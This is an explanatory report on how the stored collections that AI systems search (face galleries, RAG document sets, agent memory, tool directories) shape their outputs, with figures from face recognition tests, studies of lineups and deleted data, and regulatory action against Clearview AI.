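# Governing the reference collections that deployed AI systems search

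## What is a reference collection, and how does it shape what an AI system says?

A reference collection is a stored set of items that a deployed AI system searches when it produces an output. A face recognition system searches photographs. A chatbot for a company's staff may search the company's files. An AI agent, a program in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text, may search the web, its own notes from earlier sessions and directories of software tools. The collection is separate from the model, so changing the collection can change the output even when the model stays the same.

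Suppose police use the same software to compare a still from a shop camera with two sets of photographs. The first set includes an old arrest photograph of the woman in the still, and the software ranks that photograph first. The second set has no picture of her, so the software returns either nothing or the strangers who look most like her, depending on its settings. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, points out that the software cannot identify someone, correctly or falsely, if the collection has no picture of them.

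Changing a document in the collection can change the model's answer. If a company extends a deadline in one of its policies from 30 days to 60, a language model that reads the old document answers "30 days", and the same model answers "60 days" when it reads the new one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses this amendment as an example and notes that if the collection contains both versions, an ordinary similarity search cannot determine which is in force, because both are almost equally similar to the question.

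Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, measured the effect of such a swap. Their paper introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design in which a language model receives passages from a collection before it answers. Its models are long obsolete, but the experiment isolates the collection well. The team listed 82 political offices, such as the presidency of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked one model who held each of them, giving it Wikipedia as it stood at one date or the other. With the 2016 copy it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong copy the figures fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. (The later encyclopedia presumably still mentioned many former leaders, which may explain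 why the two low figures differ.)

### Searching a gallery of faces

The reference collection of a face recognition system is called a gallery. It contains enrolled photographs, usually tied to identities. A small gallery compiled for one purpose, such as identifying people wanted by the police, is called a watchlist.

The first step is enrolment. Software finds the face in each photograph, crops it and shrinks it, often to 112 × 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show pores or single hairs. A neural network then turns the pixels into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar faces. Face recognition specialists usually call this a template. The system stores the embedding with a label, which may be a name, a place or a web address. A search only finds similar faces and takes the identity from the label, so a wrong label gives a wrong name even when the faces match.

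A search begins with a probe, the photograph of an unknown person. The same network computes the probe's embedding, and a short piece of code compares it with each embedding in the gallery to produce a similarity score, for instance by treating each list of numbers as a point in space and measuring the distance between them. The National Academies warn against reading this score as a probability or a "percentage match", because some developers' scores run from 0 to 1 and others' from 0 to 19,000, and no standard governs what they mean. In the simplest design, the system scores every gallery entry and sorts the results. Faster designs organise the embeddings in advance, so a gallery a hundred times larger may take only twice as long to search.

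Two settings then determine what the operator sees. One is the number of candidates the system returns. The other is the threshold, the score above which it reports a match. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows the effect of the threshold in a British test of software from the company Cognitec, using a gallery of about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the software ranked the right image first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery. With the threshold at 0.9, that success rate fell to 91.9%. Without a threshold, every search for someone who is not in the gallery produces a list of wrong people, but at 0.9 none of the 3,914 searches of this kind reported anyone.

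Criminal investigators usually search a face gallery without setting a minimum similarity score, according to the National Academies. They want leads from poor photographs, where even a true match may score low, and they rely on a human reviewer to reject the false matches. The reviewer receives the faces in the gallery that are most similar to the photograph. In one demonstration, testers put a photograph of a woman among 12 million unrelated ones and searched with a picture of her sister. Every algorithm ranked the woman in the gallery first. If the testers had left her out, a stranger would have been ranked first.

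### Answering from documents

The reference collection, or corpus, of a retrieval-augmented system is the set of documents that the system can retrieve. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, describes the usual process in its *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). The operator first splits the documents into short passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the operator stores the passages and their embeddings in a vector database, which is built to find similar embeddings quickly. When a user asks a question, the same model turns it into an embedding, and the retriever finds the *k* passages with the closest embeddings. The system adds those passages to the question, and the language model answers using the combined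 text.

The mathematics in Lewis and colleagues makes the role of the corpus exact. Write *x* for the question, *y* for the answer and *z* for a passage. One of their two variants estimates the probability of an answer as

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

The first factor is the weight of a passage, which grows with the similarity between its embedding and the question's. The second is the probability that the language model writes *y* after reading *x* and *z*. The parameters of the two networks determine how to compute both factors, but the sum runs only over passages in the corpus. Replacing the corpus therefore changes which passages are in the sum without changing the parameters. Many later systems drop the weighting and paste all *k* passages into one prompt, as in the German description, but their output still depends on what the corpus contains.

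Each step can lose something. A cut at a fixed length may separate a rule from its exception, and the Datenschutzkonferenz notes that long if-then arguments can reach the model incomplete, because parts that belong together logically may not resemble the question equally. A passage's similarity to the question also doesn't show whether the passage is still valid. In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) asked version-specific questions about 34 files of software documentation covering successive versions of the same products. When asked how stable a function was in version 15.14.0 of the programming environment Node.js, ordinary RAG retrieved passages on versions 14, 15 and 16. It answered 55% of the version-specific questions correctly, against 100% for a system that recorded each passage's version and filtered by it, though the percentages are rough because there were only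 20 such questions. A company that adds a new policy to its corpus therefore also needs to withdraw the old one or mark it as superseded.

The corpus does not fully determine what the system says. The Datenschutzkonferenz describes a scenario in which all facts should come from the documents and the model should contribute only fluent language, but it admits that current technology does not always achieve this. Lewis and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, their system still gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained it.

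### What an agent adds

An agent may search many times during one task, and in several collections. The most familiar is the web. OpenAI's *Web search* guide for agents describes settings that let a developer choose live search, search of saved web content only, or no search, and limit results to as many as 100 named domains. Results are not filtered by domain unless the developer sets a limit, so this one setting determines whether an agent searches the whole public web or only a few sites.

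Stored memory is an unusual kind of collection because the agent fills it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a loop in which the agent writes, manages and later reads stored information. Errors in that information matter more when the agent acts on it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that must recall the right customer number and the refund agreed in an earlier session before it calls the payment tool. If its notes are outdated, the agent can make a wrong payment as well as give a wrong answer.

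Tools can also form a collection. A tool registry is a directory from which an agent, or the person who sets it up, selects tools, extensions or software packages. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) observes that as the number of tools grows, matching a request to the right one becomes a search problem. The agent will then run what the search returns.

In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, security researchers Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar term, "knowledge substrate", for an indexed corpus, database, memory or graph. They stress that an attacker who can alter the substrate needs no access to the model or to the user's question. "Reference collection" is slightly broader because it also includes galleries and tool registries.

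### Training data, prompts and test sets

A reference collection affects an AI system's output only when the system searches it, unlike training data, which changes the model's parameters and isn't needed once the model is running. The two often have little in common. According to the National Academies, developers rarely train face recognition models on images from the place where a customer will use them. An inspector who had seen every training photograph might therefore still not know who is in the gallery, the collection of photographs the system searches.

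The user's prompt is harder to separate from the reference collection, because retrieved passages end up in the same input as the question. But the user writes the prompt for one occasion, while the operator or a third party stocks the collection beforehand, and the user may never see what the system took from it. The definition also excludes a model's internal working memory, such as the intermediate results it keeps while processing a text. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) treats research on this working memory as separate from research on the stored memory of agents.

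A test set is used to measure a system, though it may contain its own gallery. For the British test, the National Physical Laboratory used about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 for each of six combinations of sex and ethnicity, and added pictures of 401 volunteers. Cognitec's software normally searches the Police National Database, a gallery with a different make-up. The published rates therefore describe how the software performs with the test gallery.

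### Change, deletion and tracing

Collections can change quickly, so a test result from the morning may not hold that afternoon. Huwiler and colleagues processed their 34 files, more than 700 pages, in 25 minutes and for 17 cents, with no retraining.

Operators can also delete single items. *SILO Language Models* (2023) presents it as a guarantee that an item removed from the datastore contributes to no further prediction. *Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion in 270 trials on five database systems, and no deleted item reappeared among the top 40 results. The paper also reports that deleted items leave a trace, but its experiment does not establish this. Deleting the first-ranked item shifted the average position of the top five results more than a control deletion did in 53 of 54 comparisons. However, the control deleted an item from outside the top five,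 which should leave those five unchanged, whereas deleting the first result always brings the sixth into the top five. The average would therefore move even after perfect erasure, and it still moved when the index was rebuilt from scratch. Evidence of a trace would require a comparison with an index that had never held the item.

A more serious problem is that deleted data can remain on disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a vector database. Queries no longer returned the records, but the researchers could still read all 500 embeddings from the index file. Embeddings can retain much of the original content. The team recovered about a quarter of the personal names from deleted embeddings of 98 Wikipedia biographies and the right identity from face embeddings 99% of the time, but reconstructed almost nothing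 from real intensive-care notes. The attack requires access to the raw files, such as a leaked backup, and it failed in the team's tests once they encrypted the embeddings and discarded the key. Deletion therefore removes an item from the system's answers, but an empty search result is weak evidence that the data is gone.

An output can often be traced to an item in the collection. A face search returns the gallery entry itself. A RAG system can display the passages it retrieved, and OpenAI promises answers with citations in the *Web search* guide for its general developer interface. However, a citation does not prove that the source produced the words. When Lewis and colleagues had their model write about Hemingway, the influence of the relevant passage peaked at the first word of a book title, then faded. Given only the words "The Sun" and no retrieved passage, the language model completed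 the title "The Sun Also Rises".

### Hard cases

Some companies may use the same photographs to train a matcher and to fill its gallery. The definition depends on use, so the photographs are a reference collection when the system searches them and training data when they are used to train the matcher. Deleting a woman's picture from the gallery stops the system from returning her as a candidate, but doesn't remove what the matcher learned from it. Retraining without the picture would leave the gallery entry in place, so a person who wants to remove the picture and its effect on the matcher has to ask for both deletion and retraining.

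A cached search index is also a reference collection. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a service in which ChatGPT searches pages that OpenAI has already indexed or saved, rather than the live web. Users cannot easily establish what this collection contains. Pages may be missing or out of date, OpenAI does not guarantee when it will refresh any particular page, and results may not show when a page was saved. The company tells customers not to rely on the service where they need "audit-grade evidence" of what a page said at a given moment. Live web search fits the definition more loosely still, because the collection is a search provider's index together with pages that their owners can edit at any time.

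Some reference collections are lists of fingerprints of known illegal images. A platform computes a short code from each uploaded picture and compares it with the codes on the list. The list holds no pictures or names, and the output is only yes or no. But the system still searches this stored set when it makes a decision, and, as with a watchlist, one added entry can change the outcome for every later upload. A program that only looks for exact copies involves no AI, so these lists are relevant here only when an AI system does the comparing or acts on the result. Such a list is awkward to check because the codes alone may reveal nothing about the pictures behind them. By contrast, the National Academies say an expert can, with some difficulty, turn a face embedding back into something resembling the face.

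### Who is involved

The collector gathers the items. The model supplier makes the model, the operator runs the system and decides what it searches, and the user submits the probe or the question. There are also the people or publishers whose material the collection holds.

These roles can be split between organisations or combined in one. Cognitec supplies the software that searches the Police National Database, while the images come from policing. The American company Clearview AI both collects and supplies. By the time of the National Academies report, it had taken more than 30 billion images from the public internet without consent from the websites or the people pictured, and police forces across the United States search them. In offline web search, OpenAI provides the model and the index, a customer's administrator may control who uses the service, and a website's owner can try to keep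 pages out by blocking OpenAI's crawler. A firm that runs RAG on its own computers may be collector, operator and user at once, using another company's language model.

The people in the collection usually take no part in the search, but its errors can affect them. According to the National Physical Laboratory, a false match in a police search after the event directly affects someone in the gallery, whose photograph then appears on an investigator's list of candidates, rather than the unknown person in the probe image. In the United States, the person in the gallery may never have been convicted of a crime, because arrest photographs stay in police galleries after prosecutors drop a case or a court acquits, according to the National Academies.

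## How does the choice of gallery change the result of a face search?

A larger gallery gives the software more chances to mistake someone who isn't in it for someone who is. The mix of people matters too, because software confuses people of the same sex and origin far more often than others. When the right person is missing and the search has no threshold, it still returns a stranger, who will be a more convincing match if the gallery is larger.

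### How false matches add up

The false match rate (FMR) is easy to confuse with the false positive identification rate (FPIR). FMR is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. A non-mated search is a search for someone who is not in the gallery, so every candidate it returns is wrong. FPIR is the share of non-mated searches that return a match.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs large public tests of face recognition software. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* derives the FPIR from the FMR. Suppose the software compares a probe with each of *N* people, none of whom is the person in the probe. One comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all *N* of them avoid one with probability (1 − FMR)^*N*. In every other case the search returns somebody, so

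$$\text{FPIR}=1-(1-\text{FMR})^{N}$$

Expanding the bracket gives 1 − *N* × FMR plus further terms, which are negligible when the FMR is far below 1/*N*. The formula then simplifies to FPIR ≈ *N* × FMR.

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, cites Apple's claim of an FMR of about one in a million for Face ID, its phone lock. That is a comfortable rate for a phone, which compares its user with very few enrolled faces. In a search the same rate gives these results:

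| People in the gallery | *N* × FMR | FPIR from the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 100% | 63% |
| 12 million | 1,200% | 99.999% |

The approximation fails by the time the gallery reaches a million people. *N* × FMR is the average number of false matches per search, and it is close to the probability of at least one false match only when it is small. At a million people the average is one, but some searches produce two or three false matches and about 37% produce none.

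An operator with a large gallery can raise the threshold to lower the FMR. Under the formula, keeping the FPIR at 0.3% with 12 million people in the gallery requires an FMR of about one in 4 billion. But a higher threshold also rejects more true matches, as it did in the British test of Cognitec's software.

The formula doesn't fit every product. According to NIST, most search algorithms make *N* separate comparisons, but a significant minority do not, and some of these adjust the highest scores between strangers so that the FPIR stays constant as the gallery grows. Only trial searches can establish the rate for such software. A regulator therefore can't calculate a gallery's FPIR from its size without knowing which kind of algorithm searches it.

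The formula also assumes that comparisons are independent, which is a simplification. Some probes resemble many people and others hardly anyone, so false matches are concentrated in fewer searches than the formula predicts. Relatives can push that number up, because an FMR measured on random pairs is a poor guide to how often relatives falsely match. By Grother's figures, about 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins, and when one twin is searched against a gallery that covers a whole population, the gallery will usually contain the other.

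### What the best software achieves with 12 million faces

NIST's largest mugshot test uses a gallery of 12 million people. NIST's leaderboard compares how often algorithms miss someone who is in the gallery when 0.3% of searches for people who are not in it return a false match (an FPIR of 0.3%), according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. In April 2025, the lowest error rate in the 12-million test was 0.07%, for an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. If that figure was measured at the same FPIR, the algorithm misses 7 in 10,000 people who are in the gallery and falsely matches 30 in 10,000 people who are not. In August 2026, the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had taken first place in all of the mugshot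 tests, including this one.

Face search has improved greatly. NIST (2019) reported that for at least 5% of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide. Grother now says that a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the database, the enrolled photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is adequate. He adds other caveats, including one about twins. To demonstrate, he put a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with 12 million other people and searched with later pictures. The algorithms ranked the portrait first with a high score even when the probe was a full profile from 2014.

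Two of his conditions concern the gallery. One is that the person must be in it, which an investigator usually cannot know. The other is the age of the photographs. In a test with 1.6 million border photographs, an algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men whose gallery photographs were taken in their early teens, ten years before the search. Some rival algorithms did much better, and all of them missed a smaller share of people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. Two galleries of the same people can therefore give different results if one has older photographs.

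### Who else is in the gallery

So far every pair of strangers has had the same chance of a false match. NIST's note drops that assumption. Write FMR*ᵢⱼ* for the false match rate between a probe from group *i* and a gallery photograph from group *j*, and *nⱼ* for the number of people from group *j* in the gallery. As long as the rates are small, the FPIR for a person from group *i* is

$$\text{FPIR}_i\approx\sum_j \text{FMR}_{ij}\,n_j$$

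Suppose a gallery has 8,000 people from group A and 2,000 from group B, and the matcher treats both groups alike, with a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million within either group and one in 100 million between them. For a person from group A who is not in the gallery, the group A entries contribute 0.8% and the group B entries contribute 0.002%, for a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 0.80%. For a person from group B who is not in the gallery, the group B entries contribute 0.2% and the group A entries contribute 0.008%, for an FPIR of about 0.21%. The risk for group A is almost four times as high solely because the gallery contains more people from that group.

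Searching for group A more often then multiplies the difference. If police also search for 8,000 people from group A and 2,000 from group B who are not in the gallery, they can expect about 64 false matches in group A and 4 in group B, a ratio of more than fifteen to one. This could realistically happen with galleries of arrest photographs, since a group that police arrest more often will have more pictures in the gallery and may well appear in more probes. The problem would hardly arise with fingerprints or irises. According to NIST, specialists widely believe that false matches between those do not depend on demographic group, in which case everyone searched would face the same FPIR.

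Real matchers have different false match rates for different groups, which adds a second source of inequality. Grother shows that, among men aged 20 to 35 and at a single threshold, one algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men from Poland and about 1 in 1,550 pairs of men from Ghana. In a search test with people from several world regions, a threshold nominally set for a false positive identification rate of 1 in 500 produced a false match in about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women.

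In *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) measured the combined effect of the two sources, which they call the watchlist imbalance effect. They used the open-source matcher ArcFace and photographs of about 13,000 people from MORPH, a research collection of police mugshots. In one-to-one comparisons, ArcFace confused two women almost four times as often as two men, and it confused a woman with a man about a tenth as often as two people of the same sex. They then searched galleries with equal numbers of women and men, and others where one sex made up 75% or 90%.

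In the balanced gallery, women had the higher FPIR, as the one-to-one rates would suggest. Adding women widened the gap. When men made up 75% of the gallery, the two rates were nearly identical, and at 90% men had the higher rate. The formula explains this reversal. If the rare confusions between women and men are left out, the rates should be equal when the gallery is about 80% male. The formula somewhat overstated the absolute rates but closely predicted the ratio between the sexes. An operator who knows the make-up of a gallery and the matcher's FMR for each group can therefore estimate which group will have more false matches before running any searches, as long as the algorithm works by separate comparisons.

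Correcting the imbalance is harder. Drozdowski and colleagues suggest varying the threshold with the groups involved, or adding synthetic faces until the gallery is balanced. By their formula, adding synthetic female faces to a mostly male gallery would raise the FPIR for women and barely change it for men, so the gap would close only because women were worse off. If the system discarded matches with synthetic faces, the gap would return.

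An audit can understate a matcher's bias if it uses the wrong gallery. Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, trained matchers on sets of celebrity photographs with different proportions of women and men. More men in the training data made the matchers better at recognising men and worse at recognising women. An imbalance in the gallery often has the opposite effect, presumably because each extra man is another person the matcher could wrongly rank first when the probe shows a man. If the training data and the test gallery come from the same unbalanced population, the two effects can mask each other.

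### A more convincing stranger

A low false match rate (FMR) gives an innocent person little protection if investigators search without a score threshold, as they usually do. Such a search always returns candidates, so when the person in the probe photo isn't in the gallery, the false alarm rate is 100%, as Grother notes. A bigger gallery can't raise that rate, but it can make the top candidate look more like the person in the probe.

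*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects witnesses. After a face search, American police often put the candidate's picture in a photo lineup with five "fillers", people known to be innocent. In several wrongful arrests, the witness's choice seems to have been the only evidence besides the search. The experiment recreated such lineups with 104 participants at the University of Notre Dame and mugshots of Black men from the MORPH dataset.

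Each participant first studied a photograph of a "suspect". They then sorted eight pictures into those that showed him and those that showed other men, and could not continue until they had sorted all eight correctly. After a minute's break, they saw six photographs one at a time, said whether each one was the suspect, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Everyone did this for six suspects, and the team analysed 622 lineups.

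The suspect was present in 102 of these lineups, and participants picked him 55% of the time. In the others, a look-alike took his place. To find the look-alikes, the researchers used the suspect's photograph to search galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images, excluded all pictures of the suspect, and took the face that ArcFace ranked first. The fillers for a given suspect stayed the same and came from places 21 to 25 in the 5,000-image search.

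| Source of the look-alike | Picked the look-alike | Picked a filler | Picked nobody (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

The five fillers together attracted more wrong picks than the look-alike. In the lineups from the smallest gallery, participants picked the average filler 6.4% of the time, only slightly less often than the look-alike (8.2%). With the largest gallery, the figures were 8.5% and 20.2%. The look-alike, who was also innocent, therefore stood out from the fillers much more when he came from the largest gallery. The pattern was the same without the lineups in which a participant changed their mind.

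The differences between the largest gallery and the other two are statistically significant, but the numbers are small. The 20.2% is 21 wrong picks in 104 lineups, and the experiment covered one demographic group and eight suspects. The largest gallery also came from a later release of MORPH, because the earlier one did not have enough pictures. Wrong picks barely changed when the gallery grew tenfold, from 500 to 5,000 images, but more than doubled with the further fivefold increase, when the release also changed. The average similarity between suspect and look-alike also rose more in the second step, from 0.18 to 0.25 and then to 0.41. Size may explain all of this, but so might something in the newer release. Grother says that in NIST's own mugshots some high scores between "different" people come from one person enrolled under two identities. An error of that kind would put the suspect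 himself in the lineup as his own look-alike. The researchers cleaned both releases in a similar way, which reduces this risk but does not rule it out.

Participants saw look-alikes from the 24,000-image gallery only in the second half of the study, for which the team had replaced two of the suspects. The figures for the smaller galleries combine both halves, so comparing the galleries within the second half alone would be cleaner.

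The paper also concludes that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants who picked someone rated their confidence at 6.2 on average with the largest gallery, 5.4 with the 5,000-image gallery and 5.8 with the smallest. Only the difference between the largest gallery and the 5,000-image gallery is significant. The averages include people who picked a filler, so they do not measure confidence in the look-alike alone.

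In police work, a trained examiner normally chooses from a list of candidates, but the experiment left this step out. Argueta and colleagues doubt that this step would help much, because all the candidates look more like the probe when the gallery is larger. Earlier research they review partly supports this. In one study, professional examiners were right about 70% of the time when they compared a probe with the eight most similar passport photographs from a gallery of more than a million. In another, examiners did worse with candidates from newer, more accurate algorithms because the wrong faces were harder to tell from the right one. Longer lists also led to more false alarms. In the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, the search covered about 49 million photographs and the examiner chose the ninth of 243 candidates.

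Nobody has measured how witnesses respond to look-alikes from a gallery of that size. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, though, because adding faces to a gallery can never make its best match less similar to the probe. Whatever the gallery's size, the lineup is not an independent check on the search, because the software selected the candidate for resembling the culprit's picture. A witness who remembers the culprit will tend to pick that candidate even when the candidate is the wrong person. Indiana now requires other evidence before police may hold such a lineup.

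### Is the person in the gallery at all?

Investigators could avoid many of these errors if they knew that a search was non-mated. The usual way to tell is to set a threshold, but the right threshold depends on the photograph. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) tested 36 combinations of gallery and image quality, again with Black men from MORPH. Their nine galleries held between 2,500 and about 12,900 people, with one to four photographs of each. The probes were original mugshots, blurred copies, or copies reduced to 18 × 18 or 14 × 14 pixels.

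The researchers set one threshold using good photographs and did not change it. With good probes, the system accepted at least 98.9% of the people who were in the gallery and rejected at least 99.7% of those who were not. With the 14 × 14 probes, it accepted only 0.6% to 1.7% of the people in the gallery. The best threshold was between 0.46 and 0.52 for good photographs and between 0.30 and 0.33 for the worst ones. Changing the gallery moved most of the results by a few percentage points, while changing the image quality moved them by tens of points.

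This result need not contradict the lineup experiment, because the two studies measured different things. Pangelinan and colleagues varied the number of people about fivefold and counted how often the system was right about whether someone was enrolled. Rare errors have little effect on that count. With the fixed threshold and good probes, the system accepted 0.1% of people who were not enrolled when the gallery held 2,500 people and 0.2% when it held 12,500. These figures are rounded, but such an increase could double the number of false matches while lowering accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Argueta and colleagues used a largest gallery 48 times the size of their smallest and looked only at searches where the result was certain to be wrong. Image quality can therefore be the main influence on a system's accuracy even though gallery size determines how dangerous its mistakes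 are. Pangelinan and colleagues warn against treating gallery structure as unimportant, since NIST's gallery is about a thousand times larger than theirs and Clearview's is larger still.

If a threshold is too strict for a poor photograph, the search returns no one, so nobody is wrongly accused. The risk of a false accusation arises when an investigator who gets no result lowers the threshold. Grother outlines such a procedure for Clearview's software, in which a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing and an optional second search at 42 returns two leads. In the Pangelinan study, even a threshold re-tuned for the worst photographs, with the right answers known, returned a match for between 28% and 38% of the people who were not in the gallery. Poor images can also raise scores instead of lowering them. In an example from Grother, a picture of 32 × 24 pixels received a high score against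 a different person.

Pangelinan and colleagues propose a test for whether a person is enrolled in the gallery that needs no threshold. They search the gallery with ten matchers and treat the person as enrolled only if all ten rank the same identity first. The matchers share a design and training data but started training from different random values, so each scores faces slightly differently. An enrolled person's photograph should rank first despite these differences, but when the person is absent, the matchers will often rank different strangers first. With good probes, the ten matchers produced an average of 1.0 different top-ranked identities for enrolled people and about four for absent people.

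How useful this is depends on how many of the people searched are enrolled, which police rarely know. Suppose that it is 100 out of 1,000. The rates that the team measured for its gallery of 12,926 people with one photograph each then imply the following:

| Probe | Test | Enrolled people accepted (of 100) | Absent people accepted (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mugshot | Fixed threshold | 99 | 2 |
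| Original mugshot | Ten matchers agree | 100 | 51 |
| 14 × 14 pixels | Fixed threshold | 1 | 0 |
| 14 × 14 pixels | Re-tuned threshold | 63 | 339 |
| 14 × 14 pixels | Ten matchers agree | 28 | 17 |

For good photographs the ordinary threshold is clearly better, because ten matchers often agree on the same stranger. For very poor ones, agreement finds fewer of the enrolled people than a re-tuned threshold but accepts far fewer of the absent. For people who were in the gallery, the paper reports that the agreed identity was correct in 97% to 100% of cases, against 66% to 84% for the re-tuned threshold on the worst images. But in the last row of the table, 17 of the 45 people accepted are not enrolled, so an investigator who took unanimous agreement as 97% certainty would be badly misled.

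The method may also work less well as galleries grow. A gallery of millions is more likely to contain a stranger who looks so much like the probe that all ten matchers return him, and the researchers name this as the main open question. Matchers with different designs or training data might return the same stranger less often, but the team did not test any. The poor-quality test photographs were also artificial, whereas real surveillance images combine blur with odd angles, shadows and partly hidden faces.

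Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, judge whether the top match is correct by checking where that person's other photographs rank. These should also rank near the top if the match is correct, but will probably rank much lower if a stranger came first because of a similar beard or similar lighting. In a trial with mugshots of white women, when the top two results were photographs of the same person, the probability that the person in the probe was enrolled was about 85%. The full method trains a small neural network on the ranks of three additional photographs, so it needs four photographs of each candidate. NIST's test collection has about two per person on average, and a candidate with only one arrest or driving licence photograph has no others to check.

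## What has the law done about galleries built from scraped photographs?

Courts and regulators have limited who may search the largest of these galleries, Clearview AI's, but they have not stopped it from growing. The company advertises more than 70 billion images. Data protection authorities in the European Union have fined it more than €95 million and ordered it to delete Europeans' data, but there is no public sign that it has paid or complied. The firmest restriction on its business is a 2022 settlement in Illinois that bars most private companies from using the gallery.

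### How Clearview fills its gallery

Clearview's general counsel described how the company builds its gallery in evidence to a British tribunal, and *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), a later Upper Tribunal decision in the same case, reproduces the findings. Programs called crawlers copy images from public web pages. A face detector discards pictures without faces, and a neural network turns each face in the remaining pictures into an embedding. Clearview stores similar embeddings close together to speed up searches. It also keeps each picture, the address of the page it came from, any caption and, for social media, the name and description on the profile.

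The crawlers do not bypass password protection. Clearview's own general crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away. But the company also uses images from outside contractors, whose crawlers ignore the file.

A client who uploads a probe sees up to 120 stored pictures in order of similarity. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber circle a weaker one. If no picture is similar enough, the search returns nothing. The client can open the page where Clearview found each picture, and that page may also give details such as the person's name, employer or friends.

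Clearview's gallery held about 3 billion images when *The New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020. By October 2022 it held more than 20 billion, and Clearview estimated that it was adding 75 million a day. By March 2025 the total was more than 60 billion, according to the National Law Review. If both of the later totals are roughly right, the gallery grew by about 45 million images a day between them. It contains fewer people than images, since one person may appear in hundreds of pictures, but the number of people is unknown. Each new face increases the chance that a stranger will closely resemble the probe.

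The federal appeals judge Hamilton (2026) recounts in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* that Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage. In the United States, only government agencies and their contractors now have access. US Customs and Border Protection signed up on a larger scale in February 2026, when it agreed to pay $225,000 for a year's access for its intelligence staff. When the British regulator acted in 2022, Clearview also had clients in Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic.

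PimEyes, a search service that started in Poland and now operates from outside the EU, is open to anyone. A user uploads a face and sees pictures of similar faces from the public web, and paying subscribers get links to the pages. PimEyes tells users to search only for themselves, but uploading a neighbour's photograph also works. A stalker can therefore search for someone else's face on PimEyes, while only officials can do so on Clearview. PimEyes also can't use Clearview's main legal defence, that its clients are governments.

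### Why the European fines have had little effect

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data and sets stricter conditions for biometric data that identifies someone. European regulators decided that Clearview had no legal basis. In their view, a person who appears on a public web page has not agreed to let a company compute an embedding of their face and sell searches of it. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The regulators also ordered Clearview to stop collecting data on people in their countries and to delete what it had. France added €5.2 million to its fine in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was complying.

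Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it has no place of business or customers in the EU, that the GDPR does not apply to it, and that the decision is unenforceable. The last claim is largely right in practice, because a European authority can seize assets or block a service only where it has jurisdiction, and Clearview has no European office, bank account or clients. American courts also traditionally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments.

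In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law makes some data protection violations crimes, so a prosecutor could charge the managers personally. That prospect might deter them more than a fine, because a manager wanted in one EU country risks arrest in all of them. But the complaint is only a request to investigate, which the prosecutor may decline.

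### The British case

The GDPR, which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU, covers a company with no office in the country if it offers goods or services to people there, as PimEyes does, or if its processing is "related to" monitoring their behaviour there. Clearview had given a few British organisations trial accounts, which they used for 721 searches, but the trial ended in March 2020. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, therefore had to rely mainly on monitoring when it fined Clearview £7,552,800 in May 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents.

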